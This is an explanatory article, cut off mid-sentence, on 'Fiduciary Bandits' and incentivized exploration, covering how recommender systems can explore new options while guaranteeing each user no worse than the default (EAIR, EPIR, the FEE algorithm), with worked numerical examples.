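# Fiduciary bandits and a recommender's duty to its users

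## Why exploration can cost the user who does it

A recommender system suggests options, such as routes, hotels or films, and learns how good each one is from the users who try it. Somebody therefore has to try a new option first, and that person may do worse than they would have done without the advice. In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020) ask whether a system can keep learning this way and still act as a fiduciary, meaning someone whom law or ethics binds to serve another person's interest. Their benchmark is what each user would have received by choosing alone.

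Gal Bahar, Omer Ben-Porat and Moshe Tennenholtz of the Technion in Israel wrote *Fiduciary Bandits* with Kevin Leyton-Brown of the University of British Columbia. Ben-Porat places his research between machine learning and computational game theory, and now works on recommender systems that take users' incentives into account and on strategic behaviour around large language models. According to his publication list, a preliminary version of the paper appeared at a 2019 workshop on economics and computation. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019) also circulated a preprint dated May of that year, and the final paper came out at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020. The same four researchers returned to the problem in 2025 with a faster algorithm.

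### The bandit problem

The paper belongs to the study of multi-armed bandits. Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, traces the name to a gambler who faces several identical-looking slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Each machine is an arm, and the gambler can learn what an arm pays only by playing it. Exploitation means playing the arm with the best record so far, and exploration means playing another to find out what it pays. A gambler who explores too little may spend the whole evening at a mediocre machine. Researchers were first drawn to the problem because they wanted medical trials that would produce useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

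When a recommender system explores, one user bears the risk and others benefit, unlike a gambler, who can use what he learns on his own later bets. Bahar and colleagues give the example of navigation apps such as Waze and Google Maps. An app cannot be sure about congestion on a road that no user has driven recently, so it usually offers the best known route and occasionally sends a driver down an uncertain one. If the road is clear, every later driver gains, but if it is jammed, the first driver is stuck in traffic and only the others benefit from the discovery. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, report that Waze's president and cofounder publicly admitted that the app sometimes recommends a route because it lacks information about it. They write that the company must be careful about how often it "sacrifices" drivers.

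*Fiduciary Bandits* uses a simplified model of this problem with K arms. Arm i has a reward Xᵢ, a whole number from 0 to H, which nobody knows at first. The system and the users do share a prior for each arm, a probability distribution over its possible rewards. The rewards are independent, so trying one arm gives no information about the others. Then n users arrive one at a time. Each takes one arm, collects its reward and leaves. Only the system can see the history of which arms earlier users tried and what rewards they got.

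The expected reward of arm i under the prior is μᵢ, and the arms are numbered so that μ₁ is the highest. Arm 1 is the default arm, which any sensible user would choose without the system's help. A mechanism is a rule that turns each history into a recommendation, and its social welfare is the average expected reward over all users. The system's only goal is high social welfare. It has no advertisers and earns no commission, so any conflict in the model is between one user and the users who come later. Users also don't differ in taste, so each arm gives every user the same reward.

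The most important assumption is that a single trial permanently reveals an arm's reward. In most bandit problems, rewards vary from one trial to the next, so many trials must be averaged. Here, an arm that gives one user a reward of 7 will give everyone 7. If users always followed recommendations, the best plan for a large crowd would be to send each of the first K users to a different arm, then everyone else to the arm with the highest reward. At most K users would miss the best arm, and each would lose at most H, so the average loss per user would be at most KH/n. With ten arms, rewards of up to 50 and a million users, that bound is 0.0005.

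This assumption fits the navigation example poorly, because traffic changes by the hour. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order*, concede that it is limiting and defend it as a way to concentrate on protecting individual users. It does help with that, because the crowd loses almost nothing from learning, and the only remaining objection is that a handful of people bear the whole loss.

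### Why a user would agree to explore

Real users can ignore a recommendation. Whether they will do so depends on what they know, and a small example with two arms shows how. Arm 1 pays some amount between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so its expected reward is 0.5. Arm 2 pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise pays nothing, so its expected reward is 0.4. Arm 1 is the default arm. (The rewards of arm 1 are not whole numbers here, which makes the arithmetic easier and changes nothing in the argument.)

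Suppose first that the system publishes every result. The first user takes arm 1. The second user sees the reward and switches to arm 2 only if it is below 0.4. In the other 60 percent of cases, the second user and everyone afterwards stay with arm 1, and nobody learns whether arm 2's reward is 1. Over a long run of users, the average reward is about 0.63, compared with 0.70 if everyone took the better arm. Slivkins describes this as a general failure of full disclosure. Users who see everything always exploit, because exploring would lower their own expected reward and benefit only others.

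Kremer and colleagues found a way round it, and with it they opened the field now known as incentivized exploration. Their system keeps the rewards to itself and announces only a recommendation. Users know the rule that generates the recommendations, and they know their own place in line, but they do not know what earlier users received. A mechanism of this kind is incentive compatible (IC) if a self-interested user does best to follow it. In symbols, whenever the system recommends arm j, the condition

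E[Xⱼ − Xᵢ | the system recommends arm j] ≥ 0

must hold for every other arm i. The expectation uses only what the user knows: the priors, the rule and the recommendation itself.

In the example, the first user takes arm 1 as before. The system then follows a fixed rule for the second user, recommending arm 2 if arm 1's reward was below 0.8 and arm 1 otherwise. A second user who is recommended arm 2 can infer that arm 1's reward was between 0 and 0.8. Every value in that range is equally likely, so the user's estimate for arm 1 drops from 0.5 to 0.4. Arm 2 also has an expected reward of 0.4, so the user has no reason to refuse and complies. A user who is recommended arm 1 infers that its reward was at least 0.8 and prefers to take it.

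The rule relies on a tie, because the second user is exactly indifferent between the two arms. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, use the same arms and lower the threshold to 0.799. The estimate for arm 1 then falls to 0.3995, and the second user strictly prefers arm 2, so the result does not depend on an indifferent user's willingness to choose it.

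It does depend on ignorance. The system has a record of arm 1's reward, and given that record, the same recommendation looks quite different depending on what the reward was.

| What arm 1 paid | Recommendation to the second user | Expected reward, given the record | Compared with arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | arm 2 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| 0.4 | arm 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | arm 2 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 0.9 | arm 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

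The user cannot tell the first three rows apart. Across all the histories that lead to "arm 2", the gains and losses cancel, so the user follows the recommendation. But when arm 1's reward was 0.7, the system sent the user to arm 2, with an expected reward of 0.4, even though it had the information to give them a certain 0.7. This lowered that user's expected reward by 0.3. A similar loss occurs whenever arm 1's reward is between 0.4 and 0.8, which happens 40 percent of the time.

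The third user can do even worse. The system recommends arm 2 to the third user in two cases. In one, arm 1 paid 0.8 or more, so nobody has tried arm 2 yet and the system sends the third user to test it (probability 0.2, with an average loss of 0.5). In the other, the second user tried arm 2 and it paid 1 (probability 0.32, with an average gain of 0.6). The third user can't tell which case applies, but the expected gain outweighs the expected loss, so the third user complies too. If arm 1 paid 0.95, that user loses 0.55 in expectation by complying. From the fourth user onwards, the system has seen both arms and everyone gets the better one.

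Kremer and colleagues proved that, with two arms, the best IC mechanism gives each user in turn as much exploration as the expected benefit of earlier users' discoveries can offset, starting with the histories in which arm 1's reward was lowest. In their example, exploration can continue until the fourth user. However many users there are, the number who end up with the worse arm stays below a bound that depends only on the priors. With n users, the average loss relative to a planner who could give orders shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The method works only if arm 1 has some chance of giving a reward below μ₂. Otherwise every user would know that no history could favour arm 2, and no recommendation could persuade them to try it.

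The scheme depends on keeping the history from users. Chakarov and colleagues consider a case where each user privately sees the full history with probability one half, and the system cannot tell who has seen it. A user who has seen that arm 1 gave a reward of 0.7 will refuse arm 2. Once arm 1 has given more than 0.4, the system therefore cannot recommend arm 2 in a way that every user would accept, which is the same result as under full disclosure.

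### The objection to incentive compatibility

Bahar and colleagues argue that incentive compatibility gets users to comply but does not treat them fairly. A user could ask why the system recommended an arm that, based on the system's own information, had a lower expected reward than the user's own choice, and could reasonably see the advice as a "betrayal of trust". They compare the system with a doctor who prescribes a treatment she considers inferior because the results will help later patients, which would be unethical even if society gained by it. A financial adviser who recommends a doubtful stock to improve a forecasting model would be breaking the law in places where advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty.

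A fair reply on behalf of Kremer and colleagues is that, before anyone has chosen, nobody's prospects are worse than they would be without the system, and most people's are a good deal better. The second user in the example can expect 0.5 from the scheme, exactly what arm 1 offers, while the third can expect 0.59 and every later user 0.70. A user who thought about the rule in advance would have no reason to reject it, even if they knew they would be second in line.

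The doctor example shows why this reply does not settle the matter. Patients judge a doctor by what she knew when she wrote the prescription, and it would be a poor defence to say that her policy was sound on average across everything she might have known. People may judge software the same way. Slivkins notes that the standard model leaves out any aversion to being singled out for exploration and any reluctance to follow advice given without evidence. The dispute is therefore about whose information should count. Bahar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that incentive compatibility is assessed given what the user knows, whereas the protection they want is assessed given everything the system has learned. A mechanism can have either property without the other.

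*Fiduciary Bandits* asks that each user's expected reward from the system, given the full history, be no lower than the default arm's, whatever other users gain. The paper's main version of this guarantee, ex-ante individual rationality (EAIR), applies this minimum to the lottery from which the system draws each recommendation. In slides for a talk on the paper, Ben-Porat, Bahar and colleagues show how the older scheme fails to meet it. In their example, the default arm has paid 17 and a second arm has an expected reward of 15, so any lottery that could recommend the second arm has an expected reward below 17. Similarly, in the two-arm example, the minimum is 0.7 once arm 1 has paid 0.7, and any mixture of 0.7 and 0.4 falls below it.

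## Four standards for treating each user

EAIR is one of four standards that Bahar and colleagues rank by how much a system may sacrifice one user's interests for the sake of the others. The strictest requires the system always to do its best for the current user, and the loosest guarantees that user nothing. All four can be stated using only the expected reward of arm r given the history h, written E[Xᵣ | h]. Because the arms are independent, this is the reward already observed from arm r if someone has tried it, and the prior mean μᵣ otherwise.

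The paper illustrates the standards with three arms. Arm 1 gives a whole-number reward from 0 to 30, arm 2 from 0 to 20 and arm 3 from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, so the prior means are 15, 10 and 5. Suppose the first user takes arm 1, the default, and gets 8. This reveals that the default arm gives everyone 8. Of the two untried arms, arm 2 has an expected reward above 8 and arm 3 has one below it.

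### From the delegate to full exploration

A delegate does what the user would do with access to everything the system has seen. It always recommends an arm with the highest E[Xᵣ | h], so no other arm or lottery over arms has a higher expected reward for the user. In the example, it sends the second user to arm 2. It never tries arm 3, because arm 3's expected reward is only 5 and it can always offer a guaranteed reward of at least 8. Bahar and colleagues call this the strongest guarantee a system could provide, and they accept that it may be impossible to relax in fields such as banking and health care. They object that a delegate rarely learns much, because it tries a new arm only when that arm already looks best.

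Ex-post individual rationality (EPIR) lowers the bar from the best arm available to the default arm. A mechanism is EPIR if, for every history h,

E[Xᵣ | h] ≥ E[X₁ | h] for every arm r that it might recommend.

When the default arm has paid 8, this makes no difference in the example, because arm 2 is allowed and arm 3 is not. It does matter if the default arm has paid 4 and arm 2 turns out to pay 7. A delegate would then recommend arm 2 from that point on. An EPIR mechanism could still send someone to arm 3, since its expected payoff of 5 is more than 4, and it might do so because there is a 3 in 11 chance that arm 3 pays more than 7. That user gives up a certain 7 for an expected 5. EPIR therefore protects users from doing worse in expectation than they would have alone, but it does not entitle them to the best option the system has found.

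Ex-ante individual rationality (EAIR) applies the same minimum to the whole lottery instead of to each arm in it. A mechanism is EAIR if, for every history h,

Σᵣ Pr(r | h) · E[Xᵣ | h] ≥ E[X₁ | h],

where Pr(r | h) is the probability that it recommends arm r. With the default arm at 8, suppose the system recommends arm 3 with probability q and arm 2 otherwise. The expected reward of this portfolio is 5q + 10(1 − q), or 10 − 5q, which is at least 8 as long as q is no more than 0.4. An EAIR mechanism can therefore send the second user to arm 3 with a probability of up to 40 percent. Arm 2's surplus of 2 over the default arm makes up for arm 3's deficit of 3.

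Full exploration gives users no guarantee. The recommender assigns each arm to one user, then recommends the best arm to everyone afterwards. This plan works best for a large group of users who follow its recommendations.

Any mechanism that meets one of these standards also meets the looser ones. A delegate chooses the arm with the highest expected reward, which is at least as high as the default arm's, so every delegate is EPIR. If every arm in a lottery has an expected reward of at least 8, so does the lottery, so every EPIR mechanism is EAIR. Every EAIR mechanism is also allowed when there is no guarantee to meet. Loosening the standard therefore never lowers the best achievable social welfare.

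When there are only two arms, the delegate, EPIR and EAIR standards lead to the same long-run result. The system tries arm 2 if its expected reward is at least the reward observed from the default arm. Otherwise it can't, because there is no third arm to combine with arm 2 in a lottery. In the earlier two-arm example, all three standards would give a long-run average of about 0.63, the same as publishing every result. EAIR can do better only when there is a third arm.

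### What the three-arm example yields

In the three-arm example, when the default arm's reward is 8, full exploration has only a slightly higher long-run expected reward than a delegate or an EPIR mechanism. A delegate or an EPIR mechanism tries arm 2 and then keeps the better of arm 2 and the default arm. Arm 2's reward is 8 or less in 9 of its 21 equally likely cases, and later users then get 8. In the other 12 cases, they get arm 2's reward, which is between 9 and 20. The average is 246/21, or about 11.71. Full exploration keeps the best of all three arms and averages about 11.84.

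The best EAIR mechanism uses the 60/40 lottery, and its result depends on which arm the system draws:

- If it draws arm 3, it can go on to try arm 2 whatever arm 3 pays, because arm 2's expected reward of 10 is still above 8. It therefore sees every arm, and the long-run average is 11.84.
- If it draws arm 2 and arm 2 pays more than 8, it can mix arm 2 with arm 3 until somebody has tried arm 3. If arm 2 pays 8 or less, no lottery that includes arm 3 can reach 8, and arm 3 stays untried for good. The average over both cases is about 11.72.

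Weighting the two draws by 0.4 and 0.6 gives about 11.77, so EAIR recovers around two fifths of the difference between EPIR and full exploration. The difference is small because arm 3 beats 8 only when its reward is 9 or 10.

The guarantees reduce average reward much more if the default arm, arm 1, yields slightly more than the other arms' prior means. Suppose its reward is 11. No untried arm has an expected reward that high, so no lottery over those arms does either, and all three guarantees keep every later user on arm 1. Yet arm 2 has a 43 percent chance of yielding more than 11, and full exploration would give an average reward of about 13.14.

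### What the system knows and what the user knows

EAIR depends on the system's full record h, whereas incentive compatibility (IC) depends only on what the user knows. In *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015) describe the IC constraints as arising from the users' own priors. They also show how to make any bandit algorithm IC while increasing its regret, its shortfall against always using the best arm, by only a constant factor.

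EAIR compares the lottery only with the default arm, whereas IC compares the recommended arm with every other arm, so a mechanism can be EAIR without being IC. In the 60/40 lottery, for example, a user who knows they are second in line and is recommended arm 3 can infer that nobody has tried arm 2 yet and that its expected reward is therefore still 10. Arm 3 offers 5, so the user has good reason to take arm 2 instead, even though the lottery as a whole was worth as much as the default arm. Users cannot make the system follow the lottery either, because they decide after seeing the recommended arm and do not see the portfolio, as Bahar and colleagues specified in 2025.

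EPIR does not solve this problem. If the default arm has yielded 4, an EPIR mechanism may send the second user directly to arm 3, and that user would also prefer arm 2. A delegate is always IC, because its recommendation is the best available under each history. The recommendation is therefore also the best on average over all the histories that could have led to it, and the user can work out only that average.

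This difference in information also affects the minimum. Before anyone has tried the default arm, the minimum is its prior mean of 15, so the first user must get arm 1. Once the default arm has yielded 8, the minimum for everyone else is 8, although a user without access to the record would still expect 15 from that arm. The system may therefore give that user a lottery with an expected reward of 8. The user would have done no better alone, because they would have chosen the default arm and received 8. All users have the same default arm in the model. Bahar and colleagues remark that if defaults differed, social welfare could only increase, because the system could explore more arms.

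### What the names promise

Economists use "individual rationality" for the condition that nobody loses by taking part. The system must meet this condition before it draws an arm from the lottery in the "ex ante" version, and after the draw in the "ex post" version (EPIR). In their slides, Bahar and colleagues describe EPIR as individual rationality "with forbidden lotteries".

Both guarantees concern only expected rewards, so "ex post" does not mean after the reward is known. When the default arm gives a reward of 8, an EPIR mechanism can recommend arm 2, which gives less than 8 with a probability of 8/21, or 38 percent. A user who receives a reward of 3 has no claim against the system under any of the four standards, because even a delegate would have made the same recommendation.

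The paper's abstract is harder to reconcile with its main result. It says the system can never recommend an action known to have a lower expected reward than the user would get alone. Read literally, that is EPIR. Yet the paper's main algorithm, Fiduciary Explore and Exploit (FEE), is EAIR, and in the example it would sometimes recommend arm 3, with an expected reward of 5, even though the default arm is known to give 8. The introduction explains more carefully that the system may draw an inferior arm as long as the distribution it draws from is good enough.

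The meaning of "fiduciary" also changed between versions. In the 2019 preprint, Bahar and colleagues presented EAIR as a definition of a recommender's fiduciary duty. In the published paper, fiduciary duty is the strictest standard, the one a delegate meets, and EAIR is a "compromise" between that standard and no guarantee. Under the later definition, the paper's main algorithm does not meet the standard in its title.

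The researchers have since renamed EAIR as well. An early 2025 version of their follow-up paper calls it individual rationality. The shorter name no longer indicates that the guarantee covers the lottery and not the arm it selects, although the paper stresses this distinction. Ben-Porat lists the final version as *Near-Linear MIR Algorithms for Stochastically-Ordered Priors*, with "MIR" where the earlier title had "Individually Rational".

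### What each guarantee can cost

Bahar and colleagues construct a worst case for each step on the scale to find out how much a guarantee can reduce social welfare. They assume that users follow every recommendation and that there are enough users for the reward lost to exploration to have a negligible effect on the average. All three cases rely on long shots, meaning arms that yield the maximum reward H with a probability just under 1/H and otherwise yield nothing, so their expected reward is just under 1. The figures below are for ten arms and a maximum reward of 10, so a long shot yields 10 slightly less than one time in ten.

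In the first case, the default arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other nine arms are long shots. No lottery that includes a long shot can reach an expected reward of 1, so an EAIR mechanism recommends the default arm forever and everyone gets 1. Full exploration has about a 61 percent chance of finding a long shot with a reward of 10, and its long-run average reward is about 6.5.

The second case separates EAIR from EPIR. The default arm gives a reward of 10 with a probability of just over 1/9 and otherwise gives 1. A second arm always gives 2, and the other eight are long shots with expected rewards just under 1. When the default arm gives 1, an EPIR mechanism can move to the second arm but can never try a long shot, because its expected reward is below the default's. An EAIR mechanism can combine each long shot with the second arm in a lottery. If a long shot's expected reward is 0.99,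 giving the second arm a 1 percent chance raises the lottery's expected reward to at least 1. EAIR therefore permits almost the same exploration as having no guarantee, and the average reward is about 6.9, compared with 2.9 under EPIR.

In the third case, the default arm gives a reward of 2 or 0 with nearly equal probability, a second arm always gives 1, and the other eight are again long shots. If the default arm gives 0, a delegate chooses the second arm, since a certain 1 is slightly better than the expected reward of any long shot. An EPIR mechanism only has to match 0, so it can try every arm. It averages about 4.1, while the delegate averages 1.5.

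| Case | Full exploration | EAIR | EPIR | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default arm always pays 1 | 6.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Default arm pays 10 or 1, second arm pays 2 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Default arm pays 2 or 0, second arm pays 1 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

These gaps grow with the size of the problem. In the first case, full exploration outperforms EAIR by a factor of at least H(1 − e^(−K/H)), which is about 0.63H when the number of arms K equals H. The gaps between EAIR and EPIR and between EPIR and the delegate are also of order H when K grows with H. For the second case, the printed proof omits the probability that the default arm gives a reward of 1, so its stated bound is slightly too high when there are a great many arms. With H at 10, the ratio approaches 3.5, not 4. The figures in the table include that probability.

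The first case also shows that EAIR forbids even a small expected loss to a user, however many others would gain. If a long shot's expected reward is 0.99, each of the nine users who try one gives up 0.01 in expectation, a combined loss of 0.09. These trials would raise the average reward for every later user from 1 to about 6.5, but EAIR rules them out. If the expected reward were exactly 1, EAIR would allow all nine trials.

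These gaps are not entirely due to the guarantees, however. In each of the three cases, one arm has a certain reward that is higher than a long shot's expected reward. Self-interested users who knew the priors would never agree to be the first to try a long shot, so an IC mechanism could do no better than the delegate. The higher figures are achievable only if users comply anyway. Bahar and colleagues suggest that they might, for example because the system decides for them, because they do not know all the alternatives, or because working out the expected rewards takes too much effort.

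EAIR also sacrifices far less reward when the priors are less extreme. Suppose every arm's reward is a whole number from 0 to H, with each value equally likely, except that the default arm is very slightly more likely to give H. Half the time, the default arm's reward is at most about H/2, which is the expected reward of every other arm, and an EAIR mechanism can then try them all. The other half of the time, it has to stay with the default arm, whose reward then averages about 3H/4. Bahar and colleagues prove that full exploration yields at most about 8/7 times the reward of EAIR.

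With a maximum reward of 100 and a very large number of arms, full exploration averages nearly 100 and EAIR about 87.5. EPIR also averages about 87.5 here, because the untried arms all have the same expected reward and a lottery over them doesn't raise the average. A delegate stops at the first arm with a reward above 50 and averages about 75.

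## How the system explores within the guarantee

Under EAIR, an untried arm with a high prior mean may turn out to be the best arm. Until someone tries it, the system can also combine it with a weaker arm in a lottery that still meets the minimum. If the system recommends it on its own and its reward turns out to be lower than the default arm's, the system can no longer use it to offset weaker arms.

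The order of trials therefore matters. Suppose the default arm has given a reward of 6 and three arms remain. Arm 2's reward is a whole number from 0 to 30, arm 3's is from 0 to 20 and arm 4's is from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, so their prior means are 15, 10 and 5. Suppose a system tries arm 2 and then arm 3. If both give 6 or less, which happens 7.5 percent of the time, no arm better than the default is left to combine with arm 4, so the system can never try it. A system that includes arm 4 in a lottery from the start can reduce that risk to 0.15 percent.

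EPIR needs no such planning. The best EPIR mechanism drops every arm whose prior mean is below the default arm's observed reward, tries the rest in any order, then keeps the best.

### The three phases of FEE

Fiduciary Explore and Exploit (FEE), the EAIR algorithm of Bahar and colleagues, sends the first user to the default arm and observes its reward, R₁. It then begins primary exploration, in which a plan computed in advance gives each user a lottery over untried arms only. This phase ends when an arm yields a reward above R₁, or when no lottery over the remaining arms has an expected reward of at least R₁. The phase takes at most K users, where K is the number of arms. If no arm has beaten the default by then, all remaining users get the default arm.

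If an arm has beaten it, secondary exploration begins. Let R* be the highest reward found so far. The system takes the remaining arms one at a time, skipping any that cannot pay more than R*. If an arm's prior mean μᵢ is at least R₁, the system recommends it outright. Otherwise it recommends arm i with probability

q = (R* − R₁) / (R* − μᵢ)

and the best known arm the rest of the time. This gives the user an expected reward of exactly R₁. If arm i doesn't come up, the next user gets the same lottery, and so on until somebody tries it. Rewards are whole numbers, so R* is at least 1 higher than R₁, and the denominator is at most H. The probability is therefore at least 1/H, and each arm takes H users or fewer on average.

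In the second phase, the order in which the system tries arms no longer affects what it can learn. In the first phase, a strong arm can support a weaker one only until somebody tries the strong one. The system now has a known reward above the minimum and can use it any number of times, so it can try every arm that could still be the best. It then moves to exploitation and gives all remaining users the best arm found.

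### Planning the first phase

The plan has to specify a lottery for every situation that could arise in primary exploration. In principle there are infinitely many lotteries to choose from, but Bahar and colleagues show that the system needs to consider only single arms and pairs. If arm i has a prior mean above R₁ and arm r has one below it, the useful lottery is

Pr(arm i) = (R₁ − μᵣ) / (μᵢ − μᵣ) and Pr(arm r) = (μᵢ − R₁) / (μᵢ − μᵣ).

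Its expected reward is exactly R₁, and it gives the weaker arm the highest probability that EAIR permits for that pair.

Mixing three arms offers no advantage. Suppose the default arm has paid 6 and the system gives arms 2, 3 and 4 a one-third chance each. It could produce the same probabilities by first choosing at random among three simpler options:

- with probability 10/27, a lottery that gives arm 4 a 90 percent chance and arm 2 a 10 percent chance;
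- with probability 8/27, arm 2 alone;
- with probability 9/27, arm 3 alone.

Each option has an expected reward of at least 6, so each satisfies EAIR. The long-run value of the three-way lottery is a weighted average of the values of these options, so the best option is at least as good as the lottery. Bahar and colleagues prove that every permitted lottery can be broken down this way, which means some optimal plan never mixes more than two arms.

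The system finds that plan by working backwards. Until an arm beats the default, it needs to track only R₁ and the set of untried arms. If the phase ends without a better arm, the long-run reward is R₁. If it ends with a better arm, the long-run reward is the expected maximum of that arm's reward and those of all the untried arms, because secondary exploration will reveal them. From there, the system calculates the best pair when two arms are left, then when three are left, and so on.

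There are about 2ᴷH situations, with up to K² pairs to compare in each and up to H + 1 possible rewards for each arm. Planning therefore takes O(2ᴷK²H²) time, where O omits constant factors. Ten arms with rewards of up to 50 require roughly 256 million steps, which a computer can complete before the first user arrives, but thirty arms with the same maximum reward require about 2.4 quadrillion.

### The paper's four-arm example

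Bahar and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with the three untried arms above and a default arm, arm 1, that pays from 0 to 40 and has a prior mean of 20. The true rewards of arms 1 to 4 are 6, 3, 7 and 2, which are initially hidden from the system. After the default arm pays 6, the plan pairs arm 4 with arm 2. Arm 4's prior mean is 1 below 6 and arm 2's is 9 above it, so the plan selects arm 4 with probability 0.9 and arm 2 with probability 0.1. In their example, the draw selects arm 2.

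| User | Lottery | Arm drawn | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | arm 1 for certain | arm 1 | 6 |
| Second | arm 4 (0.9) or arm 2 (0.1) | arm 2 | 3 |
| Third | arm 4 (0.8) or arm 3 (0.2) | arm 3 | 7 |
| Fourth, and later users until arm 4 comes up | arm 3 (0.5) or arm 4 (0.5) | arm 3 or arm 4 | 7 or 2 |
| Everyone else | arm 3 for certain | arm 3 | 7 |

Arm 3's reward of 7 ends primary exploration. The system still explores arm 4 because its reward could be 8, 9 or 10. The formula for secondary exploration gives arm 4 a probability of (7 − 6)/(7 − 5), or one half. A user eventually tries it and gets a reward of 2, so the system recommends arm 3 to every later user.

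The chance of starting with arm 2 and then arm 3, as this path does, is only 2 percent. Usually the second user gets arm 4, which leaves arms 2 and 3, and the system can recommend both outright. Every path eventually leads to arm 3, but the second user always gets a low reward. The lottery has an expected reward of 6 according to the system's information, but its two arms actually give rewards of 3 and 2.

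### How close FEE comes to the best possible result

No EAIR mechanism can achieve higher social welfare than the planned long-run reward. To prove this, Bahar and colleagues take an arbitrary EAIR mechanism and give it two advantages. Whenever it would repeat an arm whose reward was no higher than the default's, they substitute the default arm. As soon as any arm beats the default, they reveal the best arm without further exploration. Even with both advantages, the mechanism's social welfare can't exceed the planned reward, which is already calculated on the assumption that finding one better arm leads to the best arm.

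FEE falls short of this limit only because some users have to explore. Primary exploration takes at most K users and secondary exploration at most KH on average, and each of them loses at most H, so the average loss per user is O(KH²/n). With ten arms, rewards of up to 50 and a million users, this loss is at most about 0.026, compared with a bound of 0.0005 for full exploration. The bound is higher for FEE because FEE may have to offer the same lottery about H times before someone tries a weak arm.

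The paper calls FEE asymptotically optimal, but it defines that term as requiring a shortfall of o(1/n), meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n. A bound of O(KH²/n) shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so it doesn't meet the definition as written. The paper also describes the definition as equivalent to sublinear regret, a weaker standard that only requires the average shortfall to approach zero. FEE easily meets that standard because its expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however many users arrive.

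### Hiding exploration from users

So far, users have followed every recommendation. If they can refuse, a user who knows she is second in line will turn down arm 4 in the example, just as she would turn down arm 3 in the earlier 60/40 lottery.

The problem disappears if users have no idea of their place in line and there are enough of them. Most people who receive a recommendation for a given arm then receive it because the system has already found it to be the best. Bahar and colleagues prove that FEE is incentive compatible without any changes if

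n ≥ (24H²/δ) · max{K, H ln(4H/δ)},

where δ is the lowest probability, across all the arms, that an arm is better than every other. This is a cautious bound. With the priors in the four-arm example, δ is about 1 percent and the bound is about 1.4 billion users, although a much smaller crowd might be enough.

Users who know their exact place need a different mechanism, which the paper calls IC-FEE. It extends the condition that Kremer and colleagues needed for two arms: every arm must have some chance of paying less than the prior mean of each arm ranked below it. IC-FEE works as follows:

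1. The first user gets the default arm.
2. If R₁ is below every other arm's prior mean, users 2 to K each get the arm with the highest expected reward at that point. This wastes nothing, because every arm already meets the minimum on its own. Otherwise, they all get the default arm.
3. The system divides the remaining users into blocks of B people. In each block it picks one person at random, who gets FEE's next recommendation. The others get the arm with the highest expected reward if some arm has already beaten the default, and the default arm if none has.
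4. Once FEE has finished exploring, everyone gets the best arm found.

Users know which block they are in, but not whether they are the one exploring. The block length is

B = ⌈H/(ξγ)⌉ + 1,

where ξ and γ are positive numbers chosen so that, for every arm i, there is a probability of more than γ that all the other arms pay less than μᵢ by more than ξ. Consider a user who gets a recommendation for an arm other than the default. With probability 1/B she is the explorer, and she may lose up to H by complying. Otherwise the recommendation is a good one, and her expected gain from following it is at least ξγ. Blocks of this length are just long enough for the gain to cover the possible loss. A recommendation for the default arm is easier to accept, because it suggests either that the default arm paid well or that nothing tried so far has beaten it.

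These blocks can be very long. In the four-arm example, the system has to convince users that arm 4 might be worth taking, which depends on the chance that the other three arms all yield 3 or less. That chance is 0.24 percent, so each block has about 8,300 users, one of whom explores. IC-FEE remains EAIR, but the bound on its average welfare shortfall grows to O(KH³/(nξγ)), which is FEE's bound multiplied by the block length.

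Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis used blocks of this kind in 2015, but in their version everyone except the explorer gets the arm that currently looks best. IC-FEE can't do this until it has found an arm better than the default. If the default arm gave a reward of 6, the arm that looks best is arm 2, with an expected reward of 15. The system can't simply recommend arm 2 to the next user, because it needs that arm untried for a lottery with arm 4. Thousands of users may therefore get a reward of 6 while the system holds back arm 2.

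### A faster plan when the weak arms have a clear ranking

FEE's planning time more than doubles with each additional arm, so the method is practical only for short lists of options. Bahar and colleagues addressed this in their 2025 follow-up, which Ben-Porat lists under that year's International Symposium on Algorithmic Game Theory. They measure every reward relative to a default arm whose reward is known to be 0, so some arms have positive prior means and others negative.

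The faster method works only if the arms with negative means can be ranked by stochastic dominance. One arm dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of reward. Normal distributions with the same variance can always be ranked this way. With such a ranking, it is optimal for the system to pair any untried positive-mean arm with the untried arm whose negative mean is closest to zero, and to repeat this until no permitted pair remains. The system only has to sort the arms in advance, which takes O(K log K) time regardless of H. For 30 arms, that means about 150 comparisons.

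The proof relies on the Equivalence Lemma, which assumes that the system continues the first phase until no permitted lottery remains and only then checks whether any arm has beaten the default. As long as each lottery pairs a positive arm with a negative one and has an expected reward of exactly 0, the probability that the system tries every arm in this phase doesn't depend on which pairs it chooses.

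Suppose the means are 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the system starts by pairing 2 with −1, the −1 arm comes up with probability 2/3. The two positive arms are then both available to support the −2 arm, which gets its trial with probability 2/3. If the 2 arm comes up first instead, only the 1 arm remains to support both negative arms, and they both get a trial with probability 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6. The overall probability is

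2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/2.

Starting with 1 and −2 gives 1/3 × 5/6 + 2/3 × 1/3, which is also 1/2. The same holds in the four-arm example, where the chance that arms 2 and 3 both come up before arm 4 is 2 percent even if the system starts by pairing arm 4 with arm 3.

The order of trials therefore affects only the other half of cases, in which at least one negative arm goes untried. If the system always tries to reach the −1 arm first, it misses both negative arms with probability 1/6 and only the −2 arm with probability 1/3. If it starts with the −2 arm, it misses both with probability 1/3 and only the −1 arm with probability 1/6. When the −1 arm dominates, trying it first is better because the system is more likely to try at least one negative arm, and if it tries only one, that arm is the better one.

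### When the weak arms have no clear ranking

Without stochastic dominance, sorting by mean can give the wrong order. An arm with a lower mean is harder to fit into a lottery, but it may be more likely to beat the default or may offer a much larger reward. The researchers conjecture that the system should try negative arms in order of the index

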